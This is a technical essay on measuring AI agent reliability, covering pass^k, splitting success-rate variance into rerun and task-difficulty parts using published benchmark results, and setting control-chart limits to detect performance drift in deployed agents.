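Yao and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking those with zero or low success. This is a good way to find impossible tasks, but it could miss an ambiguous task that a sound agent passes half the time. Finding ambiguous tasks would also require reading the failed trajectories of tasks with middling success rates.

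### Does a deployment need k successes in a row?

Pass^3 measures how often an agent succeeds on all three attempts at the same task. *CHI-Bench* treats it as the meaningful measure of reliability because healthcare tasks "must succeed on every individual case", but a clinic with three patients has three different tasks. If the cases come at random from the usual mix, the probability that all three succeed is the average success rate cubed.

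Pass^8 can be much higher than the chance that eight random customers in a row all get what they need. An agent that always solves 80 percent of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 80 percent, but its chance of serving eight random customers in a row successfully is only 17 percent, the same as for an agent with an 80 percent chance on every task. *AgentWorld* interprets its pass^8 of 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which would be correct only if all eight made the same request.

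For many companies, the number of failures matters most, and it depends only on pass@1. Both of these agents will fail about 200 of 1,000 random customers. Pass^k is directly relevant when the same request recurs, such as a report that an agent prepares every night or a refund question that thousands of customers ask. It can also help a company decide what to fix, since failures that recur on the same tasks need different fixes from failures that could happen on any task.

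The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. A company whose nightly report must succeed every night for a month might choose 30, but there is no similar reason to choose 8 for customer service. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, which no finite number of runs can establish.

### Long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) propose plotting pass^k against the time a person would need for the task, and call this a reliability decay curve. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, which ranged from less than five minutes of human work to more than two hours. However, their published curves show pass@1, not pass^3. Average pass@1 across the models fell from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest.

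The fall depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the average score on programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of how long an agent's run will be, since a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task that takes a person the same time.

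Khanal and colleagues also say that they tested whether pass^k equals p^k and found "systematic violations". But they tested whether success falls faster with task length than it would if each step failed independently. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8 percent of the short tasks, so if its errors were independent, it would pass about 33 percent of tasks four times as long. It passed 22.2 percent. Errors may well cluster within a run, because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. But separate runs can still be independent of each other, which is all that is required for pass^k to equal p^k.

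Khanal and colleagues also divide the variance of success rates on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The ratio was 2.60 for MiniMax M2.5, one of the strongest models, and 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest. Both variances are between tasks, so an agent that never varied between runs could produce the same ratios. Khanal and colleagues nevertheless use the ratio to judge whether longer tasks amplify run-to-run variability, and they call a high value a sign of capability.

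If an agent always passed or always failed each task, the variance of its success rates would be m(1 − m), where m is its average success rate. MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 93.9 percent on the shorter tasks to 83.2 percent on the longer ones, and that change alone gives a ratio of longer-task to shorter-task variance of 2.44. Llama's average fell from 18.2 to 4.9 percent, which gives 0.31. Both ratios are close to the published values, so the measure mostly reflects the average success rates. The three runs of each task are enough to calculate pass^3 for each length, which would better show whether agents become less consistent as tasks get longer.

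## How much of the spread in a success rate comes from reruns rather than task difficulty?

For most agents that researchers have run repeatedly, reruns account for a quarter to a half of the variance in a single pass-or-fail result, and differences in task difficulty account for the rest. The split matters for control limits because a fixed panel repeats the same tasks, so its scores vary only through reruns.

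### Splitting the variance of one run

Suppose we pick a task at random from a benchmark and run an agent on it once, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the agent's average success rate is p̄, the result has variance p̄(1−p̄), like one toss of a biased coin. But each task has its own success probability p, so the coin's bias depends on the task we picked. The within-task variance W is the average of p(1−p), and the between-task variance B is the variance of p. Together they make up the total:

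```
W     = average of p(1 − p) = p̄ − average of p²
B     = average of p² − p̄²
W + B = p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄)
```

If an agent always solves five of ten tasks, never solves two, and solves the other three half the time, its average success rate is 65 percent, so the total variance is 0.2275. Each of the three unstable tasks has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the within-task variance W is 0.075 and the between-task variance B is 0.1525. Reruns therefore account for about a third of the total variance.

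Because B can't be negative, W can't exceed p̄(1−p̄). That limit is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent, so W must shrink as an agent approaches 100 percent. Reruns can still account for a large share of the variance that remains. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of success on every task, for example, all of its variance comes from reruns.

### Four ways to estimate W

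We can't observe p directly, but we can estimate W from four kinds of figure. N is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task.

| Available figure | Estimate of W |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score over repeated rounds | N × (standard deviation)² |
| Share of tasks that change result between two runs | half that share |
| pass^1 and pass^2 | pass^1 − pass^2 |
| Outcome consistency (C_out) | K/(K − 1) × (1 − C_out)/4 |

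W is the average of p(1−p) over tasks, where p is the probability that a run of a given task succeeds. A round's score is the average of N results, so if those results are independent, its variance over repeated rounds is W/N. Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which averages 2W over tasks. Pass^1 is the average of p and pass^2 is the average of p², so pass^1 minus pass^2 equals W.

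Outcome consistency (C_out) is the average of (2p̂−1)², which equals 1 − 4p̂(1−p̂), so the average of p̂(1−p̂) is (1−C_out)/4. This average is too low when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues don't correct their score for this, so we have to multiply the average by K/(K−1), where K is the number of runs. For five runs, that factor is 1.25.

The last three methods give the same answer when applied to the same runs. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of a task, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs have different outcomes, and half of 21/45 is 0.233. Pass^1 minus pass^2 is 0.700 − 0.467 = 0.233, and the consistency formula gives 10/9 × 0.21 = 0.233.

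The method based on whole rounds is much less precise than the one based on individual questions, because it reduces each round to one number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a simulation with 100 questions, five runs of each and a 50 percent chance of success every time. The estimate from the five round scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. Its typical error was about 71 percent of the true value, compared with 3 percent for the question-level estimate.

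### Two coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten rounds of 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds, so W is roughly 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, so reruns account for about half of it. Devstral-2 in nano-agent averaged 63.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so W is about 0.06 and reruns account for about a quarter of the total variance.

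With only ten rounds, these estimates are very rough. A 95 percent interval for DeepSWE-preview's W would run from 0.05 to beyond its maximum possible value. The published pass@5 and pass^5 narrow the range considerably. They imply that in five runs DeepSWE-preview had mixed results on 37.4 percent of tasks. If v stands for p(1−p), then for any task:

```
P(mixed results in five runs) = 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5v(1 − v)
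```

Since v is never above 0.25, the factor (1−v) is between 0.75 and 1. The share of tasks with mixed results must therefore be between 3.75W and 5W, apart from a small sampling error. The two methods compare as follows:

| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.226 | 0.232 |
| W from the standard deviation of scores | 0.113 | 0.061 |
| W from tasks with mixed results | 0.075 to 0.100 | 0.054 to 0.072 |
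| Reruns' share, from the standard deviation | 50% | 26% |
| Reruns' share, from mixed results | 33 to 44% | 23 to 31% |

The figure of one half for DeepSWE-preview is therefore probably too high, and 40 percent is a better guess. For Devstral-2 the methods agree.

The shares are similar in smaller experiments. The web-development agent that Yang and colleagues ran with MiniMax M2.7 changed result between runs on 11.5 percent of tasks, so the variance from reruns, W, was 0.058. That is about 40 percent of the total variance at the agent's 17 percent success rate. Explyt's GLM-5.1 agent had an outcome consistency of 0.59 over five runs and a W of 0.128, or 64 percent of its total variance.

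### A model of task difficulty

W and B summarise how p varies over tasks, but pass^5 depends on the whole distribution. A common model for a quantity between 0 and 1 is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a+b), and under this model reruns account for a share (a+b)/(a+b+1) of the total variance. Knowing the average success rate and W is therefore enough to fix both parameters and predict pass^5:

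```
pass^5 = a/s × (a+1)/(s+1) × (a+2)/(s+2) × (a+3)/(s+3) × (a+4)/(s+4)     where s = a + b
```

If reruns account for half of DeepSWE-preview's variance, a+b is 1, so a is 0.344 and b is 0.656. The curve is high near 0 and near 1 and low in between, so the agent nearly always fails many tasks and nearly always solves a smaller group, with fewer tasks in the middle. To calculate pass@5, we replace a with b in the formula for pass^5, which gives the chance that all five runs fail, and subtract the result from 1.

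| Agent and assumed share from reruns | pass^5, model | pass^5, measured | pass@5, model | pass@5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 50% | 13.1% | 15.5% | 59.1% | 52.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview, 40% | 16.9% | 15.5% | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, 26% | 50.7% | 49.1% | 75.6% | 76.2% |

If reruns account for 50 percent of the spread, the model predicts too few tasks on which DeepSWE-preview gives the same result every time. Lowering the share to 40 percent removes most of the error, which supports the estimate from mixed results.

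Wang proposes a simpler version in which a+b is always 1, so that reruns account for exactly half the variance whatever the agent's success rate. This is a useful default when only an average is available, but half is probably too high for many single agents. Wang checked the shape of the curve by pooling answers from several models of similar accuracy, which makes disagreement between models indistinguishable from disagreement between runs of one model. In Wang's fits, a+b also tends to fall as accuracy rises, so the share from reruns falls too. DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 follow this pattern, with a+b at about 0.7 and 0.35 respectively.

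### Converting Princeton's consistency scores

W can also be calculated from Princeton's published scores, but only if they use the corrected formula. The original formula, in Princeton University's *Methodology*, divided the sample variance of a task's results by p̂(1−p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. When a task has both passes and failures, that ratio is always K/(K−1), so the result was negative and the software replaced it with 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore got the same 0 as one with three, and the old score was the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result.

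Princeton's τ-bench table of June 2026 evidently still used the old formula, since it covers 26 tasks and all 13 of its scores, from 0.31 to 0.77, are rounded multiples of 1/26. These scores are lower than the corrected formula would give, so comparing them with corrected values for equally hard tasks makes the agents look more erratic than they are. The agent with 65.4 percent accuracy and a score of 0.31 is further from the maximum possible variation than that comparison suggested.

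The old scores still put bounds on W, because 1 minus a score is the share of tasks with mixed results. For the agent with 65.4 percent accuracy, reruns account for 61 to 82 percent of the variance. For the agent with 59.2 percent accuracy and a score of 0.65, they account for 29 to 38 percent, so the two agents still differ widely.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the correction and lists 15 agents, with results averaged over GAIA and τ-bench. Five of them convert as follows, if we treat the two benchmarks as one pool with equal weights:

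| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | W | Total variance | Reruns' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.041 | 0.166 | 24% |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.053 | 0.189 | 28% |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 0.097 | 0.223 | 43% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 56% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.097 | 0.200 | 48% |

Across the 15 agents, the share due to reruns ranges from 24 to 56 percent, with a median of 41 percent. The four agents with accuracy above 74 percent have the four lowest values of W. This is partly because W cannot exceed p̄(1−p̄), which is small when accuracy is high. But their shares are also mostly lower than the other agents', so they are steadier from run to run than their accuracy alone would make them.

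W can also reflect faults in the test. Princeton researchers found three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, such as browsing to a website that hosted a copy, and blocked all three. If an agent finds such a copy in some runs but not others, the difference adds to W even though it doesn't reflect the agent's skill.

### The intraclass correlation

Researchers in psychology and medicine have long reported the same split as the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is B/(W+B). An ICC of 0.7 means that reruns account for 30 percent of the variance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied it to agents, running each question 64 times. They used GAIA's three levels of difficulty and 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The table gives some of their results for two models with web search,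 along with the W that they imply:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.09 |

W here includes more than the model's own variation. Runs longer than 120 seconds counted as failures, and a language model graded the answers, so slow servers and inconsistent grading could both add to W.

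Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the level 3 results that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o, because its ICC is twice as high. But GPT-5's W is also about twice as high, so two runs of it would disagree on about 19 percent of the level 3 questions, compared with about 9 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ICC is low because it failed almost everything, so its success rate differed little between tasks and B was small. W measures how much an agent varies between runs, whereas the ICC shows only how the variance divides between tasks and reruns.

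They also advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC improves. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o but had a much lower ICC. With 64 runs of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference from run-to-run variation is only 0.7 points, so that variation can't explain the gain.

The published ICC also depends on the number of runs. For GPT-4o at level 3, it was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that hard questions need 32 or more runs. Most of the fall, however, comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed success rates as B. That variance includes run-to-run noise equal to W/K. Adding this noise to GPT-5's level 1 results predicts an ICC of 0.796 for two runs, and they reported 0.797. Subtracting W/K, as Wang does, would largely remove the bias, though an estimate from two runs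 would still be noisier than one from 64.

### Comparing two agents

Reruns account for a larger share of the variance when comparing two agents on the same tasks. The rerun variance of the difference between their results is the sum of their W values. The task variance is the variance of the difference in p, which is small if the same tasks are hard for both agents.

Wang measured both sources of variation for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation from reruns, which the paper calls prediction noise, was usually larger than variation from tasks, or data noise. On MATH500, the standard error due to tasks was typically less than half of that due to reruns. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to tasks was about a sixth of that due to reruns.

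Averaging several runs can therefore make much smaller differences between models detectable. On the 164 problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex, two models near 50 percent accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to pass a standard significance test if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

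Temperature can change how much of the spread comes from reruns without changing the total spread. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, Wang found that the task part was larger at temperature 0.2 and the rerun part was larger at 0.8, with about the same total. Lowering the temperature did not have this effect in the much longer agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

Wang argues that error bars based only on repeated runs are wrong for most benchmarks, because people want to know how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. He makes an exception for cases where only a specific set of questions matters. This exception applies to a company that reruns a fixed panel to see whether its agent has changed.

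### Prompts and judges

Success rates also vary when experimenters test the same agent with different prompts or judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the variance from each source by trying every combination of several prompts, judges and items, with repeated calls for each combination.

In one application, three judge models rated 141 answers for safety. The choice of judge and its interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73 percent of the variance of the average rating. Prompt wording by itself and repeated calls each accounted for less than half a percent. Ratings of individual items varied a lot between repeated calls, but this variation mostly averaged out. Adding more items would not average out the differences between judges, so ordinary error bars become more misleading as a benchmark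 grows.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, items accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and the prompt terms for 2.7 percent. Messing also cites work by Romanou and colleagues in which meaning-preserving changes to the input explained nearly half of the variance in performance. The effect of wording evidently depends on the model and the kind of rewording, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for agents that use tools.

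If a company keeps the same prompt and the same judge, its choice of prompt and judge adds no variation from one period to the next. W already includes the judge's inconsistency on repeated grading.

### When tasks fail together

The formula W/N for the variance of a score assumes that the tasks in a round succeed or fail independently. If a slow server makes many of them fail on the same day, scores will vary more than that. With c as the average covariance between the results of two different tasks in the same round, the full formula is:

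```
variance of a round's score = W/N + (1 − 1/N) × c
```

Even a very small covariance between tasks can widen the spread in the success rate. With 500 tasks and a W of 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points if results are independent. A correlation of just 0.001 between tasks, too small to notice by looking at individual tasks, raises it to 1.7 because 500 tasks form almost 125,000 pairs.

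W can be estimated from individual tasks or from whole-round scores. Only the whole-round estimate is affected by which tasks fail together, so if it is clearly larger, something is making tasks fail together. Pan and colleagues list this kind of excess variance, called overdispersion, among the problems with failure records from systems in use.

For DeepSWE-preview, the estimate from scores is 1.1 to 1.5 times the one from mixed results, and for Devstral-2 it is 0.8 to 1.1 times. With ten rounds of independent tasks, chance alone would produce ratios from 0.3 to 2.1, so neither agent shows evidence of a shared cause. But the check is weak, because ten rounds would reveal a shared cause only about half the time even if it doubled the variance of the scores. With 30 rounds, the check would reveal such a cause about 85 percent of the time.

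A high ratio has two common causes. One is a shared period effect, such as an overloaded server or an unavailable website, which affects tasks throughout the round. The other is clustering, in which one failure causes others, as in the web projects that Yang and colleagues studied. If the tasks there were independent, the MiniMax agent's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, but chains of failures could move it by 6 points. We can tell the two causes apart by checking whether the extra failures fall within a few groups of related tasks or across the whole benchmark.

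If all the rounds ran on the same day, the comparison can't reveal differences between days.

### Separating runs, days and endpoints

A nested experiment can measure these parts separately. An endpoint is one address at which a provider serves a model, such as a particular cloud region. Suppose a company runs the same 100 tasks twice a day, for ten days, at each of two endpoints. That makes 4,000 runs, with pairs of runs nested within each combination of task, day and endpoint. The company can then count how often different kinds of pairs disagree:

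| Two runs of the same task | Half the share that disagree |
|---|---|
| Same day, same endpoint | W under constant conditions |
| Different days, same endpoint | W + variance of p over days |
| Same day, different endpoints | W + variance of p between endpoints that day |

Suppose half the rate at which two runs of the same task disagree is 0.100 for runs on the same day and 0.104 for runs on different days. The chance of success on a task then has a variance of 0.004 across days. The standard deviation of the daily scores, unlike this variance, shows whether tasks tend to get harder on the same days. With two runs of each of 100 tasks per day, it would be 2.3 percentage points if each task varied independently, and 3.9 points if a quarter of the variance across days were common to all tasks, because the common part doesn't average out over tasks.

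The company should shuffle the task order so that the same tasks don't always run at the busiest hour. It should also run both endpoints at the same times so that a website failure doesn't look like a difference between them. With only two endpoints, the company can compare those two but can't estimate how much endpoints vary in general. Messing likewise treats judges as specific, deliberately chosen models.

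The number of days limits the precision of the whole design. With ten days, the estimated variance of the daily scores has a standard error of about 47 percent, no matter how many runs the company makes each day. So beyond two runs per task per day, extra money is better spent on more days than on more runs.

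## How wide should the control limits be?

DeepSWE-preview solves, on average, 34.4 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If it reran those tasks every period, its control limits would be 4.5 percentage points above and below that average. If it attempted 500 new tasks of the same kind every period, the limits would be 6.4 points above and below. They are wider with new tasks because tasks differ in difficulty, which can change the score only when the tasks change.

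### Deriving the limits

Suppose the score for a period is the average of NK results, from K runs of each of N tasks. On a fixed panel, each task's success probability p stays the same from period to period, so the score changes only because of run-to-run variation. One run of a task has variance p(1−p), and W is the average of this variance over the panel. If the results are independent, the score has variance W/(NK).

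With new tasks, the score also depends on which tasks arrive. The average of K runs of a randomly drawn task has variance B + W/K, because repeating a task averages out the luck of each run but not the difficulty of the task. Averaging over N tasks divides this variance by N. The standard deviations (SD) are therefore:

```
fixed panel:                SD = √( W/NK )
new tasks, one run each:    SD = √( (B + W)/N ) = √( p̄(1 − p̄)/N )
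new tasks, K runs each:     SD = √( B/N + W/NK )

control limits = p̄ ± 3 × SD
```

The formula for new tasks with one run each is the binomial formula behind the ordinary P chart. It needs only the average success rate, whereas the other two formulas also need W, which has to come from repeated runs.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between rounds gives a W of 0.1125 and a B of 0.1132. The limits, in percentage points either side of the average, are:

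| Tasks per period | Runs of each | Fixed panel | New tasks | Binomial formula, counting every run as a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| 50 | 1 | ±14.2 | ±20.2 | ±20.2 |
| 50 | 5 | ±6.4 | ±15.6 | ±9.0 |

If W is about 0.09, the lower value suggested by the tasks with mixed results, the limits for the 500-task panel would be ±4.0. The limits for new tasks run once would stay the same, because they depend only on the total variance.

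### Where the binomial formula goes wrong

On a fixed panel, binomial limits are too wide by a factor of 1/√r, where r is the share of the variance that comes from reruns. For DeepSWE-preview that factor is 1.4. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, reruns account for about a quarter of the variance, so the factor is 2 and the binomial formula gives ±6.5 points when ±3.3 would be right.

Binomial control limits can hide a real decline. If DeepSWE-preview's success rate on the 500-task panel fell by 5 points, the next score would be below the correct lower limit 63 percent of the time, but below the binomial lower limit only 18 percent of the time.

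With repeated runs of new tasks, the binomial formula makes the limits too narrow. Five runs of each of 50 new tasks produce 250 results, and a P chart that treats them as 250 separate tasks has limits of ±9.0 points instead of ±15.6. An unchanged agent would then set off a false alarm in about one period in twelve, instead of one in 370. The actual variance is 1 + (K−1) × B/(W+B) times what the binomial formula predicts, or 3.0 times here, so the 250 runs are only as informative as 83 new tasks run once.

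Repeating the same new tasks narrows the limits only a little. With 50 new tasks, the limits can't get narrower than ±14.3 however often the company runs them, because repetition doesn't remove the variation due to the tasks' difficulty. Spending the 250 runs on 250 different tasks would bring the limits to ±9.0. On a fixed panel, the width depends only on the total number of runs, so 500 tasks run once and 50 tasks run ten times give equally narrow limits if W is the same. The larger panel covers more kinds of work, but repeated runs let the company measure W as it goes.

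#### Live streams in practice

The number of tasks in a real stream is rarely the same every day, so the limits have to change with N. With DeepSWE-preview's success rate, they would be ±15.9 points on a day with 80 tasks and ±8.2 on a day with 300. Fixed limits would raise too many alarms on quiet days and too few on busy ones.

Customers also ask many of the same questions. If 500 requests consist of 100 questions, each asked by five customers, they resemble five runs of 100 tasks, and the limits should be about ±11 points instead of ±6.4. A company that ignores this could blame its agent when many customers happen to ask the same hard question on the same day.

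Limits set at three standard deviations also work badly when an agent almost always succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts 50 new tasks a day and solves 98 percent of them on average. The upper limit would be 104 percent, which no score can reach. The lower limit would be just above 92 percent, so four failures in a day would set off an alarm. An unchanged agent has four or more failures on 1.8 percent of days. Calculating the probabilities directly from the binomial distribution avoids the problem. In this example, setting the alarm at five failures gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 percent.

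A company that has both a live stream and a panel can compare them to help explain a fall in the success rate. If the rate falls on the stream but not on the panel, the customers' requests have probably changed. If it falls on both, the agent or something it depends on is a more likely cause.

### What the limits can detect

The table shows how many periods pass, on average, before a lasting fall in DeepSWE-preview's success rate produces a score outside the limits. These averages hold if scores are normally distributed and the fall does not change their standard deviation.

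| Design | 5-point fall | 2-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel, 500 tasks run once | 1.6 periods | 21 periods |
| New tasks, 500 run once | 3.9 | 50 |
| Fixed panel, 50 tasks run five times | 3.8 | 50 |
| Fixed panel, 50 tasks run once | 39 | 190 |
| New tasks, 50 run five times | 48 | 210 |
| New tasks, 50 run once | 82 | 250 |

A chart based on one run of each of 50 tasks is close to useless for detecting falls of this size. An unchanged agent sets off a false alarm every 370 periods on average, and a 2-point fall on 50 new tasks makes alarms only about one and a half times as frequent. Even on the 500-task panel, a 2-point fall takes about three weeks to show on a daily chart and almost two years on a monthly one. A 1-point fall takes about 100 periods.

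#### Comparing with the published run counts

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about 9 rounds of each agent to detect a 2-point difference between two agents and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. With that many rounds, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A control chart asks a different question, since it compares one agent with its own known average. Its false-alarm rate is also much lower, at about 0.3 percent. The two calculations are:

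```
comparing two agents:     rounds of each       = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / change²  =  15.7 × SD² / change²
one period on a chart:    rounds in the period = (3 + 0.84)² × SD² / change²         =  14.8 × SD² / change²
```

Here 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. The comparison includes a factor of 2 because both agents' scores vary, and the chart uses 3 instead of 1.96 because its limits are stricter. These differences nearly cancel, so the chart needs about as many rounds as the comparison: 9 in a period to catch a 2-point fall and 34 to catch a 1-point fall. A company can therefore use the published numbers as a rough guide to the size of each monitoring period, although they are meant for comparing two agents.

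With nine rounds of the 500-task panel per period, the limits are ±1.5 points and the chart catches a 2-point fall in one period 84 percent of the time. Although this takes 4,500 runs per period, the chart signals the fall after about 5,400 runs on average, compared with about 10,500 with one round per period.

#### Adding up small shortfalls

The chart misses small changes because it checks only whether each period's score is outside the limits, without combining scores across periods. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of deviations from the average. A common version adds the amount by which each score falls below the average, minus an allowance of half a standard deviation. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative and signals when it exceeds five standard deviations. A similar total tracks scores above the average.

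By a standard approximation, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about every 470 periods, slightly less often than the ordinary chart. On the 500-task panel, it would detect a 2-point fall after about 7 periods instead of 21, and a 1-point fall after about 21 instead of 100. However, it needs an accurate average for its centre line. If that line is a point too high, the chart will signal as quickly as it would for a real 1-point fall.

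### Continuous scores

When a task has a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, the limits are set above and below the mean by three times the measured standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of runs. Continuous scores have no equivalent of the binomial formula, so repeated runs are the only way to find out how much they vary.

In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107 AUC, and using a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091. If a company ran this task once per period, its control limits would be ±0.032. If its provider then replaced the larger model with the smaller one without notice, the average score would fall by 0.0091, and the chart would take about 63 periods to signal. With 21 runs per period, the limits would be ±0.0070, and the chart would have about an 82 percent chance of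 signaling in the first period after the replacement.

Narrower limits don't always make changes easier to detect. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from 2007, the standard deviation fell to 0.0060, but the larger model's advantage fell further, to 0.0027. They estimate that telling the two models apart would take about 82 runs of each on the 2007 flights, compared with 21 on the 2006 flights. A company choosing a score to chart should therefore compare the score's standard deviation with the size of the changes that matter.

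A few strange runs in the baseline can also widen the limits. Including the ten runs that broke the data rules raises the median standard deviation to 0.0133 and would widen the limits for a single run from ±0.032 to ±0.040. Such runs are easier to monitor on a separate chart that counts rule violations.

### How certain are the limits?

The limits of ±4.5 points are based on ten rounds, which are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the observed standard deviation of 1.5 points is 1.0 to 2.7, so the right limits could be anywhere from ±3.1 to ±8.2.

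If the true standard deviation were 2.7 points, limits of ±4.5 would give a false alarm in one period in ten. If it were 1.0, false alarms would almost never happen, but the chart would catch a 3-point fall in only 7 percent of periods instead of 46 percent. Published estimates of how many runs are needed are just as uncertain, because they also assume a known standard deviation. The 9 rounds needed to detect a 2-point difference could be as few as 5 or as many as 30.

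Helm and colleagues give a formula for the false-alarm rate when the limits come from w earlier values. If all the values are independent and normally distributed, the probability of a false alarm in the next period is:

```
P( |t| > k × √( w/(w + 1) ) )
```

Here k is the number of standard deviations, and t follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For k = 3, the formula gives:

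| Baseline rounds | Average false-alarm rate | One false alarm in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 19 periods |
| 10 | 1.9% | 53 periods |
| 25 | 0.7% | 140 periods |
| 200 | 0.3% | 320 periods |

These rates are averages over many possible baselines. A company whose ten baseline rounds happened to be unusually similar would have a false-alarm rate much higher than one in 53.

With a ten-round baseline, the multiplier would have to rise from 3 to about 4.3 to bring the false-alarm rate back to three in 1,000 periods. The limits would then be ±6.4 points, the same width as the binomial limits. Ten round scores alone are therefore too little information to justify limits narrower than the P chart's.

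Calculating the limits from individual task results is better, because 500 tasks with ten runs each determine W to within a few percent. Even if DeepSWE-preview's W is known only to lie between 0.075 and 0.100, the limits range only from ±3.7 to ±4.2. Wang warns that this method works only when random variation is independent from question to question, so the company should also check the limits against the spread of the round scores.

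Other experiments suggest that 1.5 points is a reasonable standard deviation for a panel of this size. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations and found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. They cite work by Shen and colleagues that found a median of 1.2 points on the same benchmark. An agent with a very different success rate could have a very different standard deviation.

#### Bad rounds in the baseline

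A baseline can also include a round in which something went wrong. Such a round raises the standard deviation, which widens the limits and makes the round harder to detect. With ten rounds, no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average of all ten, so even a disastrous round will fall within three-standard-deviation limits. The baseline must have at least 11 rounds before any of its own scores can fall outside those limits.

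DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent may be an example. Its ten scores averaged 31.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the lowest was 28.8, or 2.6 standard deviations below the average. It was the only one of the twelve configurations to fail a normality test. One failure in twelve tests at the 5 percent level is unremarkable, and the low round may have been bad luck. But if it had another cause, we could not have detected that with limits calculated from these ten scores.

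### Which differences belong inside the limits?

The formulas assume that success probabilities stay the same between periods unless the agent changes. A hosted model may break this assumption, because its endpoint can perform slightly better on some days than on others. Whether these differences set off alarms depends on how the company groups its results when it calculates the limits.

A subgroup is a set of results treated as coming from the same conditions. Variation within subgroups sets the limits, so differences that occur only between subgroups stand out. A company can treat each day as a subgroup and measure how much repeated runs differ on the same day. It can also measure how much daily scores vary over several weeks, in which case the limits include ordinary differences between days.

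Suppose the 500-task panel has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from reruns, and the endpoint moves the true success rate from day to day with another standard deviation of 1.5 points. The two methods give different charts:

| | Limits from same-day reruns | Limits from daily scores |
|---|---|---|
| Width | ±4.5 points | ±6.4 points |
| Days with an alarm when nothing lasting has changed | about 1 in 30 | 1 in 370 |
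| Chance of catching a lasting 5-point fall on a given day | 59% | 26% |

The choice between same-day reruns and daily scores as the basis for the limits matters more as the number of runs per day grows. With nine rounds a day, the limits from same-day reruns shrink to ±1.5 points, but those from daily scores shrink only to ±4.7, because extra runs on one day can't average out that day's conditions. The narrower limits would set off an alarm on one day in three.

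#### For and against including the endpoint

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka deliberately included differences in the endpoint in their measured variation. They fixed the agent versions and model names, but the provider could change the software, load or routing at any time, and they argue that no team using a hosted model can hold these constant. The variation they measured is therefore what such a team would experience. Narrow limits would produce alarms about conditions the team can't change, and its engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

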